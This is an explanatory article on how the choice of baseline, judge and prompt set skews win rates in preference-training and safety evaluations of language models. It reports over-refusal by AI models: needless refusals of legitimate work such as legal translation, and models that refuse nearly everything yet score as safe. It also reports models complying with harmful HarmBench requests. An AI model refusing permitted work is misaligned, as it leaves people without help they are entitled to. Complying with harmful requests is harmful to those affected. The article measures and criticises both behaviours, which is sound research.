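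### Preferred answers in Anthropic's dialogue data

Anthropic's helpfulness-and-harmlessness dataset, usually called Anthropic HH, contains about 170,000 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, many of them requests for information or advice. Each conversation ends with two possible replies and a label showing which one a human rater preferred. Researchers often use the preferred reply as a baseline.

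It is unclear which model wrote this baseline's replies. Rafailov and colleagues attribute them to "a large (although unknown) language model", and Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeat the description in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*. Anthropic's paper on the dataset dates from 2022, so the replies are at least that old. A "preferred" reply is only the one a rater liked better of two, so it could still be poor or harmful.

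In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO was the only computationally efficient method they tested that improved on the dataset's preferred replies, with Pythia-2.8B as the underlying model and GPT-4 as the judge. Xiao and colleagues used the same model, judge and baseline to test generalized self-imitation learning (GSIL), which trains a model to favour the preferred replies over replies it generates itself and needs no rejected replies from the dataset. GSIL won about 60% of the time, more than ordinary fine-tuning or a similar earlier method called SPIN.

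These papers show that the main attraction of stored answers is that they don't change, so a later team can test its method on the same prompts against the same text without running anyone else's model. But a 60% win rate needs careful interpretation, because a model that imitated the preferred replies perfectly, including their variety, would win about 50% of the time. GSIL's objective makes a model concentrate on a narrower set of likely replies, which may be enough to beat a stored reply drawn from a wider range. Some of its advantage could therefore come from greater consistency, which users may welcome but which a model can gain without any new knowledge.

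Stored answers also become easier to beat as pretrained models improve. If a newer underlying model added one unit of strength, GSIL's 60% win rate would rise to about 80% with no change to the training method. An author could mistake that increase for progress in alignment. Running the older methods on the new model would reveal the mistake, because their scores would rise too.

A shared dataset name can mislead readers in the same way as a shared benchmark name. In Imai and colleagues' table, DPO scores 69.3% on Anthropic HH with Pythia-2.8B, which is its win rate over a fine-tuned starting model. GSIL's 60%, on the same dataset with the same underlying model, is a win rate over the dataset's preferred replies. Because the baselines differ, comparing the two figures gives almost no evidence about which method is better.

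### Rivals run below their best

A direct comparison with a rival method avoids many of these problems, but only if the rival is tested fairly. Sampling temperature alone can decide the result. Rafailov and colleagues had people compare outputs from one PPO model at temperatures 1.0 and 0, and the outputs at 1.0 won just 17% of the time. The starting model, sampled at 0.25, won 43% of the time against the same PPO model at temperature 0. A bad temperature therefore made the trained model look much worse than the model it had started from.

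This effect is far larger than the difference between DPO and PPO. DPO won 58% of human verdicts against PPO at temperature 0. The Bradley-Terry model implies that DPO would have won about 87% against PPO at temperature 1.0, and readers could have mistaken it for a major advance in summarization. Rafailov and colleagues instead tested PPO at several temperatures and used the best one for this comparison.

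"Direct Preference Optimization" had more difficulty finding a good PPO baseline for dialogue. A publicly available model trained with PPO on Anthropic HH did no better than the untrained Pythia-2.8B with any prompt or temperature tried, so beating it would have proved little. As a rough stand-in for PPO, the paper used a procedure that generates 128 replies and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO matched or beat it. This is respectable evidence for DPO, since the procedure is a strong competitor that requires a great deal of compute, but it doesn't show how a well-trained PPO model would have done on dialogue.

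Training settings also matter. Imai and colleagues ran ordinary DPO only at the common default of β = 0.1, but ran MixDPO with two distributions and three learning rates for each. The extra attempts give MixDPO a small advantage through luck alone. If six equally good versions were each tested on 425 prompts, with independent errors of about 2.4 points, the best would score around 3 points above the average. The actual advantage should be smaller because the versions answered the same prompts, and it can't explain a gain of 11.2 points.

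A more serious possibility is that a β of 0.1 was a poor choice for these datasets. MixDPO can change the average β during training as well as its spread, and on Anthropic HH the average fell. Some of MixDPO's gains may come from finding a better average, which ordinary DPO could match with a little tuning. Running DPO at several values of β would test this.

Lu and colleagues' experiments show how hard it is to compare training methods fairly. They trained all the models with settings from an established DPO recipe, including β = 0.05, which should favour DPO over older rivals. But they also selected the new losses for doing well under those settings. On a separate task, writing positive film reviews, they varied β for several methods. DiscoPOP did better than DPO at some low values but had trouble converging at 0.01 and below or at 2.5 and above, which a test at 0.05 alone would not have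 shown.

A fair baseline is sometimes too expensive to build. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of raters' time to compare summaries. They acknowledge that a fair test of ordinary fine-tuning would have required a similar effort from people writing excellent summaries, which they couldn't afford. Their results show that training on human feedback beats imitating Reddit users, but not that it beats imitating skilled writers at the same cost.

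### An audit from another field

These cases show how a weak baseline can make a method look better than it is, but not how often this happens. In another field, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed work that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, the review judged that 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

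They also found evidence that researchers in the field tend to leave unfavourable results out of their papers or not publish them at all. This makes weak baselines more damaging, because the comparisons that would correct an inflated claim are the least likely to be published.

The audit shows that weak comparisons can account for most of the claimed improvements in a technical literature. It didn't cover alignment research, where the share could be much lower or higher than 79%. A similar count for preference training would require much more than the reported win rates, because a 58% win rate over PPO would be reported the same way whether the researchers spent a month tuning PPO or ran it once with the default settings.

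## Harmful answers and refusals as baselines in safety evaluation

Harmful answers are a weak baseline in safety evaluation because almost any other response, including a refusal, beats them. Researchers testing whether training has made a model safer often compare it with a model that still complies with dangerous requests, or with stored answers that a rater rejected.

### What a win over a harmful answer shows

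Suppose a user asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and the baseline replies with instructions for filling a room with the gas. A flat refusal, a vague reminder to be careful with chemicals, and a clear warning never to mix bleach with ammonia or acids would all beat that reply on harmlessness. Each win shows only that the candidate's answer was less harmful than the baseline's. Only the clear warning would protect the user, but each of the three answers counts as one win. Even a harmful answer can win if its instructions are less complete than the baseline's.

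The problem also arises when the baselines are rival methods. Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on preferences generated by a larger model. GPT-4 compared the new model's answers to harmful requests with those of models trained by other methods. Against two of these rivals, the new model won or tied more than 75% of the time. But these rivals were even less safe than the new model, which the researchers acknowledge was not as safe as Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's own chat model of the same size.

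A model can top a preference ranking by expert judges even though they often find fault with the safety of its answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons of medical answers made by clinicians, who also rated the answers for harmlessness on a scale from −2 to +2. GPT-OSS-120B ranked highest on preference, yet 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were −1 or lower, the threshold for a clinically meaningful failure. Llama-3.3-70B ranked second from last among the twelve models listed but had a failure rate of 6.8%. The models didn't all face the same questions, so the failure rates don't show which model is more dangerous.

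### Splitting the win rate by the baseline's safety

In this invented example, the baseline gives harmful answers to 40% of prompts. The candidate wins 98% of those comparisons and 50% of the rest.

| Baseline's answer | Share of prompts | Candidate's win rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40% | 98% | 39.2 points |
| Acceptable | 60% | 50% | 30.0 points |
| All prompts | 100% | 69.2% | 69.2 points |

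The two separate win rates show that the candidate is no better than the baseline when the baseline's answer was acceptable. A reader who sees only the 69.2% would probably conclude that the candidate gives better answers in general. A developer whose current model rarely gives harmful answers would gain almost nothing by switching to the candidate.

If these two win rates stay fixed, each additional percentage point of harmful baseline answers adds 0.48 points to the overall win rate. The candidate would score 52.4% against a baseline that was harmful on 5% of prompts and 88.4% against one that was harmful on 80%. The overall win rate can also rank candidates in the wrong order when their baselines differ. A second model that wins 60% of comparisons with acceptable answers is more useful than the first, but against a baseline that was harmful on 10% of prompts it would score 63.8%, well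 below the first model's 88.4%.

To make the split, the evaluator must label each baseline answer as harmful or acceptable. The labels don't depend on the candidate, so every candidate is tested on the same two groups of prompts. But the evaluator still can't tell from a 98% win rate in the harmful group whether the candidate's own answers were safe.

Labelling both answers fixes that problem but creates another. The group in which both answers are safe excludes every prompt on which the candidate gave a harmful answer, so different candidates are judged on different sets of prompts. A model that often gives harmful answers can look good in this group because its worst answers are excluded. Evaluators should therefore also report the number of prompts in each group.

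### How often rejected answers are harmful

The rejected answers in a safety dataset may not be harmful. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to check this for 160,800 pairs from Anthropic HH, the dialogue dataset whose preferred replies serve as an ageing baseline in many papers. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo read every conversation and answer yes-or-no questions about the last reply, such as whether it was helpful, whether it was a refusal and whether it was "harmless to the human".

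| Label | Preferred replies | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| Helpful | 78.2% | 70.3% |
| Refusal | 4.8% | 4.8% |

By these labels, only about one in ten rejected replies was harmful, as was about one in 17 preferred replies. In 73% of pairs, the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness gave no reason to prefer either reply. The paper prints one pair about a person who wants to shoot holes in a flag. One reply, which is useless but poses little danger, tells the person to stop asking questions about the United States government.

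These rates limit how much harmful references can inflate a win rate over the whole dataset. The candidate in the invented example would score 52.8% against the preferred replies and 55.0% against the rejected ones. In the previous section, GSIL beat the preferred replies about 60% of the time. If its test prompts resembled the full dataset, harmful replies would account for less than three of the ten points above 50%.

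Revel and colleagues stress that the labels are not ground truth. As a check, they had two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, label a random 1% of the data, and found high agreement on harmlessness. This agreement is weaker support for the labels than it seems, because nearly all the replies were harmless. Two labellers who each marked 92% of replies harmless at random would agree 85% of the time.

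The wording of the question may also have allowed some harmful replies to count as harmless. For example, a reply that helps a user defraud somebody else could be judged harmless "to the human" in the conversation.

The averages also don't show differences between prompts, since the dataset combines ordinary requests for help with conversations about harmful subjects. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the conversations were about harmful subjects and contained all the harmful replies. Then 42% of the rejected replies in that quarter would be harmful, about the same as in the example above. The audit is good evidence against treating every rejected answer as harmful, but an evaluator who uses only part of the dataset would still need to label the answers in that part.

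### HC-RLHF and the comparison between safe answers

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, report a win rate for prompts on which both answers were safe. Their method, HC-RLHF, extends Safe RLHF. Both methods use a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harmfulness, each trained on human preferences. Safe RLHF trains a language model to earn high rewards while keeping its average cost below a limit. HC-RLHF adds a safety margin during training and then tests the trained model on held-out prompts. It returns no model unless the test shows with high confidence that the average cost is within the limit.

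The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and a smaller Qwen model with each method. For each prompt, the cost model labelled each of the two answers safe or unsafe, and the reward model picked the more helpful one. When both answers were labelled safe, HC-RLHF beat Safe RLHF 70.21% of the time with Llama and 92.2% of the time with Qwen2.5. If the cost model's labels were correct, harmful baseline answers can't account for these wins.

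A more serious concern is that both methods trained their language models against the same reward and cost models used to judge them. The 92.2% win rate may therefore show that HC-RLHF is better at earning high scores from this reward model, but not necessarily that it is more helpful.

Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini compare answers to 100 unseen prompts, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. With ties counted as half, HC-RLHF's helpfulness win rate over Safe RLHF was 62.5% for Llama and 64% for Qwen2.5. Unlike the reward-model comparison, this test wasn't limited to pairs of safe answers, so the change of judge may not fully explain Qwen2.5's drop from 92.2% to 64%. Still, the drop suggests that the reward model overstated HC-RLHF's advantage on Qwen2.5.

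The harmlessness results from the same test show how much the starting model raised the scores. Ties again count as half.

| Comparison on harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF against the starting model | 85.5% | 76% |
| HC-RLHF against the starting model | 89% | 85% |
| HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF | 58.5% | 58% |

With Llama, the older method scored 85.5%, so most of HC-RLHF's lead over the starting model came from the safety training both methods share. HC-RLHF did better in the direct comparison, but with 100 prompts its win rates are only about two standard errors above 50%.

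A safer baseline also produced more ties. On a separate set of prompts about crime, privacy and other sensitive subjects, the judge had instructions to put harmlessness first. HC-RLHF's Llama model tied with its starting model on 20% of these prompts and with Safe RLHF on 55%.

### SHARD and the tie between safe answers

Almost all comparisons can end in ties. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for getting models to give safe and useful answers to sensitive requests that they would otherwise refuse. The model rewrites the request to bring out a legitimate need behind it, then revises its original answer to meet that need. It can then train on the revised answers that a judge found more helpful.

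They tested the revision step on seven open models, using 939 prompts from the Do-Not-Answer dataset and 3,267 from LinguaSafe. Gemma 4 31B compared each model's original answers with its revised ones, picking the more helpful answer in each pair and, separately, the more harmful one. Both judgments allowed ties.

On harmlessness, the judge declared ties on 96.9% to 100% of the Do-Not-Answer prompts and 90.6% to 99.8% of the LinguaSafe prompts. After fine-tuning, the six models with reported results tied with their original versions on 91.0% to 100% of test prompts. (Two appendix tables give slightly different tie rates for Phi-4, 99.0% and 97.1%, and for Qwen3.5 27B, but both show almost nothing except ties.)

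With ties counted as half, these harmlessness win rates are all between about 46% and 55%. They aren't comparable with HC-RLHF's 89%, because SHARD's baselines had already received safety training and the judge seldom rated one answer more harmful than the other. The result supports the modest claim that the method did little damage to safety on these prompts.

A tie doesn't show that either answer is safe, because two equally harmful answers also tie. Manoranjan and colleagues therefore add tests that score each answer separately. After fine-tuning, Mistral 7B tied with its original version on 95.7% of prompts, but it complied with 38.8% of the requests in HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The two results are compatible because the prompts were different, but treating the ties as proof of this model's safety would have been a serious mistake.

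The judge may also have missed some differences. On a sample of 50 comparisons, its harmlessness verdicts matched the majority of three human raters 81.6% of the time. If it called nearly all of these pairs ties, as it did elsewhere, then most of the disagreements were over pairs that people rated as different and the judge called ties. Two other language models agreed with its harmlessness verdicts on 94% to 99% of prompts, so the verdicts are less likely to reflect a quirk of one judge, though all three models may miss the same differences.

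### When refusals win and when they lose

Whether a refusal wins depends largely on the judge's instructions. For dangerous requests, a rubric in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tells the judge to prefer the clearer, briefer and more polite refusal, and to penalize actionable harmful detail. A judge instructed only to pick the answer that better meets the user's needs will usually penalize a refusal.

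Manoranjan and colleagues used the second kind of instruction for helpfulness, which made the original models' refusals easy to beat. The table shows their LinguaSafe results before fine-tuning, averaged over the seven models.

| Severity of the request | Wins | Losses | Win rate with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 31.9% | 32.0% | 50.0% |
| Sensitive | 36.3% | 38.8% | 48.8% |
| Harmful intent | 53.0% | 29.0% | 62.0% |
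| Explicitly harmful | 63.4% | 21.4% | 71.0% |

The researchers explain that the original models already answered mild requests adequately but usually refused explicitly harmful ones. SHARD therefore gained most on the explicitly harmful requests. About 81% of LinguaSafe's prompts fall into the two most severe groups, and a dataset with more benign requests would have produced a lower overall win rate for the same method. Baseline refusals thus inflate a method's helpfulness scores, much as harmful baseline answers inflate its harmlessness scores.

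The gains on severe requests may still be valuable. Someone who uses alarming words to ask about a danger may have a good reason, and safe information would serve that person better than a refusal. But an answer can be more helpful than a refusal without being especially helpful.

Refusals also vary in quality. When asked how to build a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), the original Mistral 24B declined but named places to practise hacking legally. The SHARD version declined with a vague offer of help with cybersecurity, and it lost the comparison. This result fits the user studies summarized in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), in which people generally preferred refusals with explanations and alternatives.

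Reward models can be biased for or against refusals. Revel and colleagues studied one before and after its developers added Anthropic HH to its training data. The model scored refusals 0.12 points lower than otherwise similar replies before the addition and 0.61 points higher afterwards, although refusals were equally common among the preferred and rejected replies. The 0.61-point advantage is small on a scale that spans almost 15 points, but it could decide close comparisons if evaluators used such a model as the judge.

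### Absolute rates beside the win rates

The remedy is to count harmful answers and needless refusals directly, for both the candidate and the baseline, and to report these counts alongside separate win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness. Elhassan and colleagues also recommend reporting safety failures separately from preference. The invented figures below show what each measure adds.

| Candidate | Harmlessness win rate over a harmful baseline | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Helpfulness win rate over a safe baseline |
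|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 98% | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Answers vaguely | 98% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Answers carefully and usefully | 98% | 1% | 3% | 60% |

The harmlessness win rate doesn't distinguish these candidates, and the two useless ones, the model that refuses everything and the vague model, have a slightly lower rate of harmful answers. Counting needless refusals identifies the model that refuses everything. The vague model does well on both harmful answers and needless refusals, so its weakness shows only in the helpfulness comparison.

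An overall refusal rate is no substitute, because it mixes justified refusals with needless ones. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts about biological research, Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model but barely distinguished dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% doesn't give the rate of harmful answers either. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) points out that a model may neither refuse nor do harm, for instance when its answer is incomplete.

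Needless refusals are easiest to count on plainly legitimate work. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports refusals on 6.4% of translations and 7.2% of summaries, as determined by majority vote among three language-model judges that agreed almost perfectly. The SHARD results lack such a figure, even though the method is meant to reduce excessive caution. Manoranjan and colleagues used XSTest, a benchmark designed to detect needless refusals, but report results only for the 200 prompts that a model should refuse. The five models with reported results refused 81.5% to 95.5% of these.

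Absolute rates depend on classifiers, which make mistakes in both directions. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a judge meant to detect successful attacks wrongly flagged 61% to 70% of answers to harmless prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a judge that accepted step-by-step advice on running a deepfake advertising campaign without the consent of the person shown, because the answer ended with a section on ethics.

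Classifier errors matter most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a hypothetical classifier catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. A model that answers 1% of prompts harmfully would get a measured rate of 3.8%, and one that answers 2% harmfully would get 4.5%. The second model gives harmful answers twice as often, but the measured rates differ by less than a point, and most of the flagged answers are harmless. Having people check the flagged answers and a sample of the rest would give a much better estimate.

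An average can also combine very different harms. The SHARD version of Llama-3.3-70B complied with 24.3% of HarmBench requests overall, but the rate was 69% for requests to reproduce copyrighted text and 2.5% for the standard category, which tests dangerous compliance more directly.

Finally, absolute rates can reach their limit just as win rates do. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, rated 99.8% of the answers from SHARD's Qwen3.5 9B safe and 100% of those from the 27B version, so these scores can't show which model is safer. A model that gives no harmful answers on 100 prompts could still have a true harmful-answer rate of about 3%. Harder prompts can reveal differences between models. On the paper's main prompts, the same classifier rated 96.2% of answers from SHARD's Mistral 7B safe, much like the other models, but on HarmBench Mistral had the highest compliance rate of the seven models.

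## Ceiling effects and baselines that separate methods poorly

When several candidates win nearly every comparison, their win rates cluster near the top of the scale and no longer show which candidate is better. This ceiling effect can come from a baseline that loses almost everywhere or from a judge that makes mistakes. A very strong baseline causes a floor effect, where win rates cluster near zero.

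### A baseline that loses almost everywhere

GPT-4 scored 95.3% on AlpacaEval's first leaderboard, so a better model could improve on only about 38 of the 805 prompts. A model that also won a quarter of those would score 1.2 points higher. The standard error of GPT-4's score is about 0.7 points, so even this improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance.

A stronger baseline removes this kind of ceiling, but not one that comes from the judge.

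### Judge error as a cap on the win rate

Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict on a fraction e of prompts, whichever answer is really better. A candidate whose answers are better on a share p of prompts gets credit for the true wins that the judge recognizes, p(1 − e), and for the true losses that the judge mistakes for wins, (1 − p)e. Adding the two gives

observed win rate = e + (1 − 2e)p.

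At e = 0.1, a perfect candidate scores 90% and a hopeless one scores 10%.

| True win rate | Observed win rate at e = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0% |
| 98% | 88.4% |
| 90% | 82.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 0% | 10.0% |

This is a special case of an equation in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). They define the true win rate by an average human expert's preferences and let the judge's accuracy depend on which side should win. Uneven errors can raise a score as well as lower it. If a judge recognizes 95% of the candidate's true wins but only 70% of the baseline's, a candidate that is as good as the baseline scores 62.5%.

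When a judge errs at the same rate e in both directions, every gap between two candidates' win rates is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so it shrinks by one fifth at e = 0.1. A weak baseline, by contrast, mainly shrinks the gaps near the top. But judge error badly distorts log-odds near the top. Take two invented candidates with true win rates of 98% and 90% against the baseline. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better one should win 84% of direct comparisons. A judge with e = 0.1 reports win rates of 88.4% and 82.0%, and subtracting the log-odds of those figures predicts only 63%. The same judge would have reported 78% in a direct comparison.

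People can tell the two kinds of ceiling apart by reading the answers to the prompts that a candidate lost. If human readers find that the candidate's answer was better in most of these losses, judge errors are limiting the score. In the same example, the stronger candidate is recorded as losing on 11.6% of prompts, and judge errors account for 9.8 of those percentage points, or 84% of the losses.

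A single error rate is a crude assumption, since a judge should find it easier to pick the better answer when the other is plainly bad. GPT-4 could not have scored 95.3% if the judge had reversed a tenth of its verdicts in that comparison. The judge could still make far more mistakes when the two answers are close in quality. A better-matched baseline leaves more room for candidates' scores to differ, but it also gives the judge harder decisions.

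An evaluator who knows e can solve the equation for p. At e = 0.1, an observed 82% becomes (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 90%. Estimating e requires human verdicts on a sample of the same comparisons. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that papers typically publish the judge's raw average without even a confidence interval.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction is also risky when the judge is poor. Dividing by 1 − 2e magnifies any sampling error in the observed rate. At e = 0.1, an error of one point becomes 1.25 points, and at e = 0.4 it becomes five.

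Sharing one correction between two candidates can be worse, because a judge may be more reliable on one model's answers than on the other's. Fiedler tested this on questions with known answers, where the judge marked each response right or wrong. In this setting, the equivalent of 1 − 2e is the judge's accuracy on right answers plus its accuracy on wrong ones, minus one. On biology questions with Mistral Large as the judge, it was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, which is close to guessing. In one biology comparison, a shared correction gave high confidence that the worse model was better. Fiedler measured accuracy but notes that the same bias affects win rates.

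### Informative prompts

A leaderboard with a fixed baseline compares two candidates indirectly. If both beat the baseline on a prompt, or both lose to it, that prompt doesn't help rank them.

Suppose 20 candidates are each compared with the same baseline. If k candidates beat the baseline on a given prompt and the rest lose, the prompt separates each of the k winners from each of the 20 − k losers, which is k(20 − k) of the 190 possible pairs of candidates.

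| Candidates that beat the baseline | Pairs separated | Share of the 190 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 53% |
| 5 | 75 | 39% |
| 2 | 36 | 19% |
| 1 | 19 | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

The counts are symmetrical, so a prompt on which 18 candidates win also separates 36 pairs, and one on which all 20 win separates none. Each prompt requires 20 verdicts, however many pairs it separates. Very weak and very strong baselines both waste prompts because they make nearly all the verdicts alike. Even an ideal baseline leaves almost half the pairs unseparated on each prompt, whereas a direct comparison separates two candidates whenever the judge prefers one of them.

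### An experiment with 22 baselines

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much this matters. They tested 22 models, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. Five open models served as judges: DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of GPT-OSS and two sizes of Qwen3. Each judge compared every pair of models on every prompt, for 866,250 comparisons in total.

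The researchers could use these verdicts to reconstruct the ranking a leaderboard would have shown with any of the 22 models as its baseline. They compared each of those rankings with the same judge's all-pairs ranking, obtained by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of models the same way, 0 when they agree on half the pairs and −1 when one reverses the other.

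With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B. The ranking based on it had a tau of 0.957 with the all-pairs ranking and disagreed on 5 of the 231 pairs of models. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest of the 22 models, with a tau of 0.818 and 21 disagreements. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, was the second worst at 0.827. Agreement was highest for baselines in the middle of the ranking and low for those at either end.

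o3 did so badly as a baseline because it beat all 21 rivals on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts showed only that o3 was better than every other model. The researchers also calculated each baseline's share of informative prompts, averaged over all pairs of models. This share ranged from 45% for o3 to 61% for o3-mini, the benchmark's apparent default. Baselines with a higher share generally produced rankings closer to the all-pairs ranking, and the share accounted for 59% of the variation in agreement.

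The 45% figure overstates how well o3 separates models as a baseline. If two thirds of the prompts separated no models, the average share of informative prompts could not exceed 33%. It can reach 45% because the judge used five labels, and the calculation counts a prompt as informative when o3 beat one model clearly and another slightly. An ordinary win rate records both results as losses for those models. If we count only wins and losses, at most 110 of the 210 pairs of rivals can differ on a prompt, and o3's share falls to 17% or less.

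Using more prompts improved the rankings from most baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and around 600 prompts, single-baseline rankings on average agreed with human rankings about as well as the all-pairs ranking did. The ranking with o3 as the baseline agreed much less well, even with the full set of prompts.

A small pilot can identify a baseline that separates methods poorly. The researchers estimated each baseline's informative share from only ten prompts and 3 to 22 models. These estimates correlated at 0.86 or higher with the shares from the full data, and they always placed the strongest and weakest models among the three least informative baselines.

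### How many prompts a small edge requires

Suppose one candidate gets the better verdict on 55% of the informative prompts and its rival on 45%. To find out how many prompts an evaluator needs to detect this edge, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a sign test, which ignores prompts with equal verdicts and asks whether the remaining split could plausibly be luck. They required a false-positive rate of at most 5% in a one-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting a real edge. If q is the better candidate's share of the informative prompts, the usual approximation is

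n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5))².

For q = 0.55, this gives 617 informative prompts. Dividing by the share of prompts that are informative gives a total of 1,012 prompts for o3-mini (61% informative) and 1,372 for o3 (45%). Arena-Hard has 750 prompts.

| Split on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total at 61% informative | Total at 45% informative |
|---|---|---|---|
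| 55–45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60–40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65–35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70–30 | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75–25 | 23 | 38 | 52 |

The benchmark is large enough to detect a 60–40 split with either baseline, but too small to detect a 55–45 split with any of the baselines. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of each difference, needs somewhat fewer prompts than the sign test. In a simulation based on pairs of models with an edge of about five points, where 54% of prompts were informative on average, it needed 930 prompts, compared with 1,143 for the sign test.

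By the same formula, 750 prompts can detect a split of about 56–44 with o3-mini and 57–43 with o3, so o3 is only slightly worse as a baseline on these figures. But an evaluator who reports an ordinary win rate doesn't get the benefit of the five labels. At an informative share of 17%, detecting a 55–45 split would take about 3,500 prompts, and 750 prompts could detect only a split of about 61–39.

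A very weak baseline can waste far more prompts. In the earlier invented example, methods A and B had strengths of 0.5 and 0.3, so A would beat B in 55% of direct comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the two verdicts on each prompt are independent, A also gets the better verdict on 55% of the informative prompts, and the choice of baseline changes only how many prompts are informative.

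| Baseline's strength | A's win rate | Informative prompts | Total prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 98.9% | 2.4% | about 25,600 |
| −2 | 92.4% | 15.3% | about 4,000 |
| 0.4 | 52.5% | 50.1% | about 1,230 |
| 2 | 18.2% | 28.1% | about 2,200 |
| No baseline, A against B | 55.0% | 100% | 617 |

The baseline that gives A a 98.9% win rate requires more than 40 times as many prompts as a direct comparison. In practice, verdicts on the same prompt are unlikely to be independent, because both methods can easily win when the baseline answers badly. This would usually make informative prompts even rarer.

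### The baseline's effect compared with the judge's

Evaluators usually take more care over the judge than over the baseline. To test whether this is justified, Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their rankings with human votes from Chatbot Arena. The table shows Kendall's tau with the human ranking.

| Judge | All-pairs ranking | Best baseline | Worst baseline | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
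| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.562 | 0.371 | 0.191 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.581 | 0.371 | 0.210 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.505 | 0.200 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.505 | 0.276 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.410 | 0.229 | 0.181 |

Going from the worst judge to the best raises the all-pairs figure from 0.333 to 0.514, a difference of 0.181 (misprinted as 1.81 in the paper's text). Going from the worst baseline to the best adds between 0.181 and 0.305, depending on the judge. The paper concludes that the baseline matters about as much as the judge, and often more.

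It is safer to say that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge. The researchers tested 22 baselines but only five judges, and the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of options. The standard deviation, which is a fairer comparison, is about 0.07 across the judges and between 0.04 and 0.07 across the baselines, so a typical change of judge matters at least as much as a typical change of baseline. The exact numbers are also uncertain, because the paper's detailed tables differ from the summary used here. With DeepSeek-V3, for example, the gap between the best and worst baselines is 0.257 in the tables and 0.191 in the summary.

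A poor baseline can undo the benefit of a good judge. GPT-OSS 120B with its worst baseline agreed with people less than Qwen3 8B, a far smaller model, did with its best.

### Does a middling baseline always work best?

The main evidence for the inverted U is agreement between single-baseline rankings and the same judge's all-pairs ranking. This agreement is a reasonable measure of how much an evaluator loses by using one baseline instead of comparing every pair. It doesn't show that either ranking is right, because any bias in the judge affects both.

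Agreement with people was much lower. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average tau with the human ranking was 0.480 across the 22 baselines, which means that about a quarter of the pairs were in the opposite order. Comparing all pairs didn't solve the problem. For every judge, the best single baseline agreed with people better than the all-pairs ranking did. Some of that advantage is luck, because it comes from picking the best of 22 noisy results. But a ranking that people contradict on a quarter of the pairs is a weak standard for choosing among similar baselines.

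The evidence against very strong baselines is much firmer than the evidence against weak ones. In the detailed tables, o3 was the worst baseline for all five judges, measured against either the all-pairs ranking or the human one. Llama 4 Maverick was a poor baseline for three judges but better than average for the two GPT-OSS models. The clearest case against a weak baseline comes from a smaller test on AlpacaEval's prompts, with 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Using Falcon 40B, the weakest model, as the baseline produced a ranking with a tau of 0.600 against the all-pairs ranking, while the two best baselines reached 0.964. Falcon's ranking ordered 11 of the 55 model pairs differently from the all-pairs ranking, and the best two rankings each differed on one pair.

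*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used each of 18 models in turn as the baseline and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. For most of the strong judges, agreement fell as the baseline got stronger. This supports the case against strong baselines, but the trend slopes downward rather than forming an inverted U. One possible reason is that all 18 models ranked highly on Chatbot Arena, so even the weakest may have won often enough to be a useful baseline.

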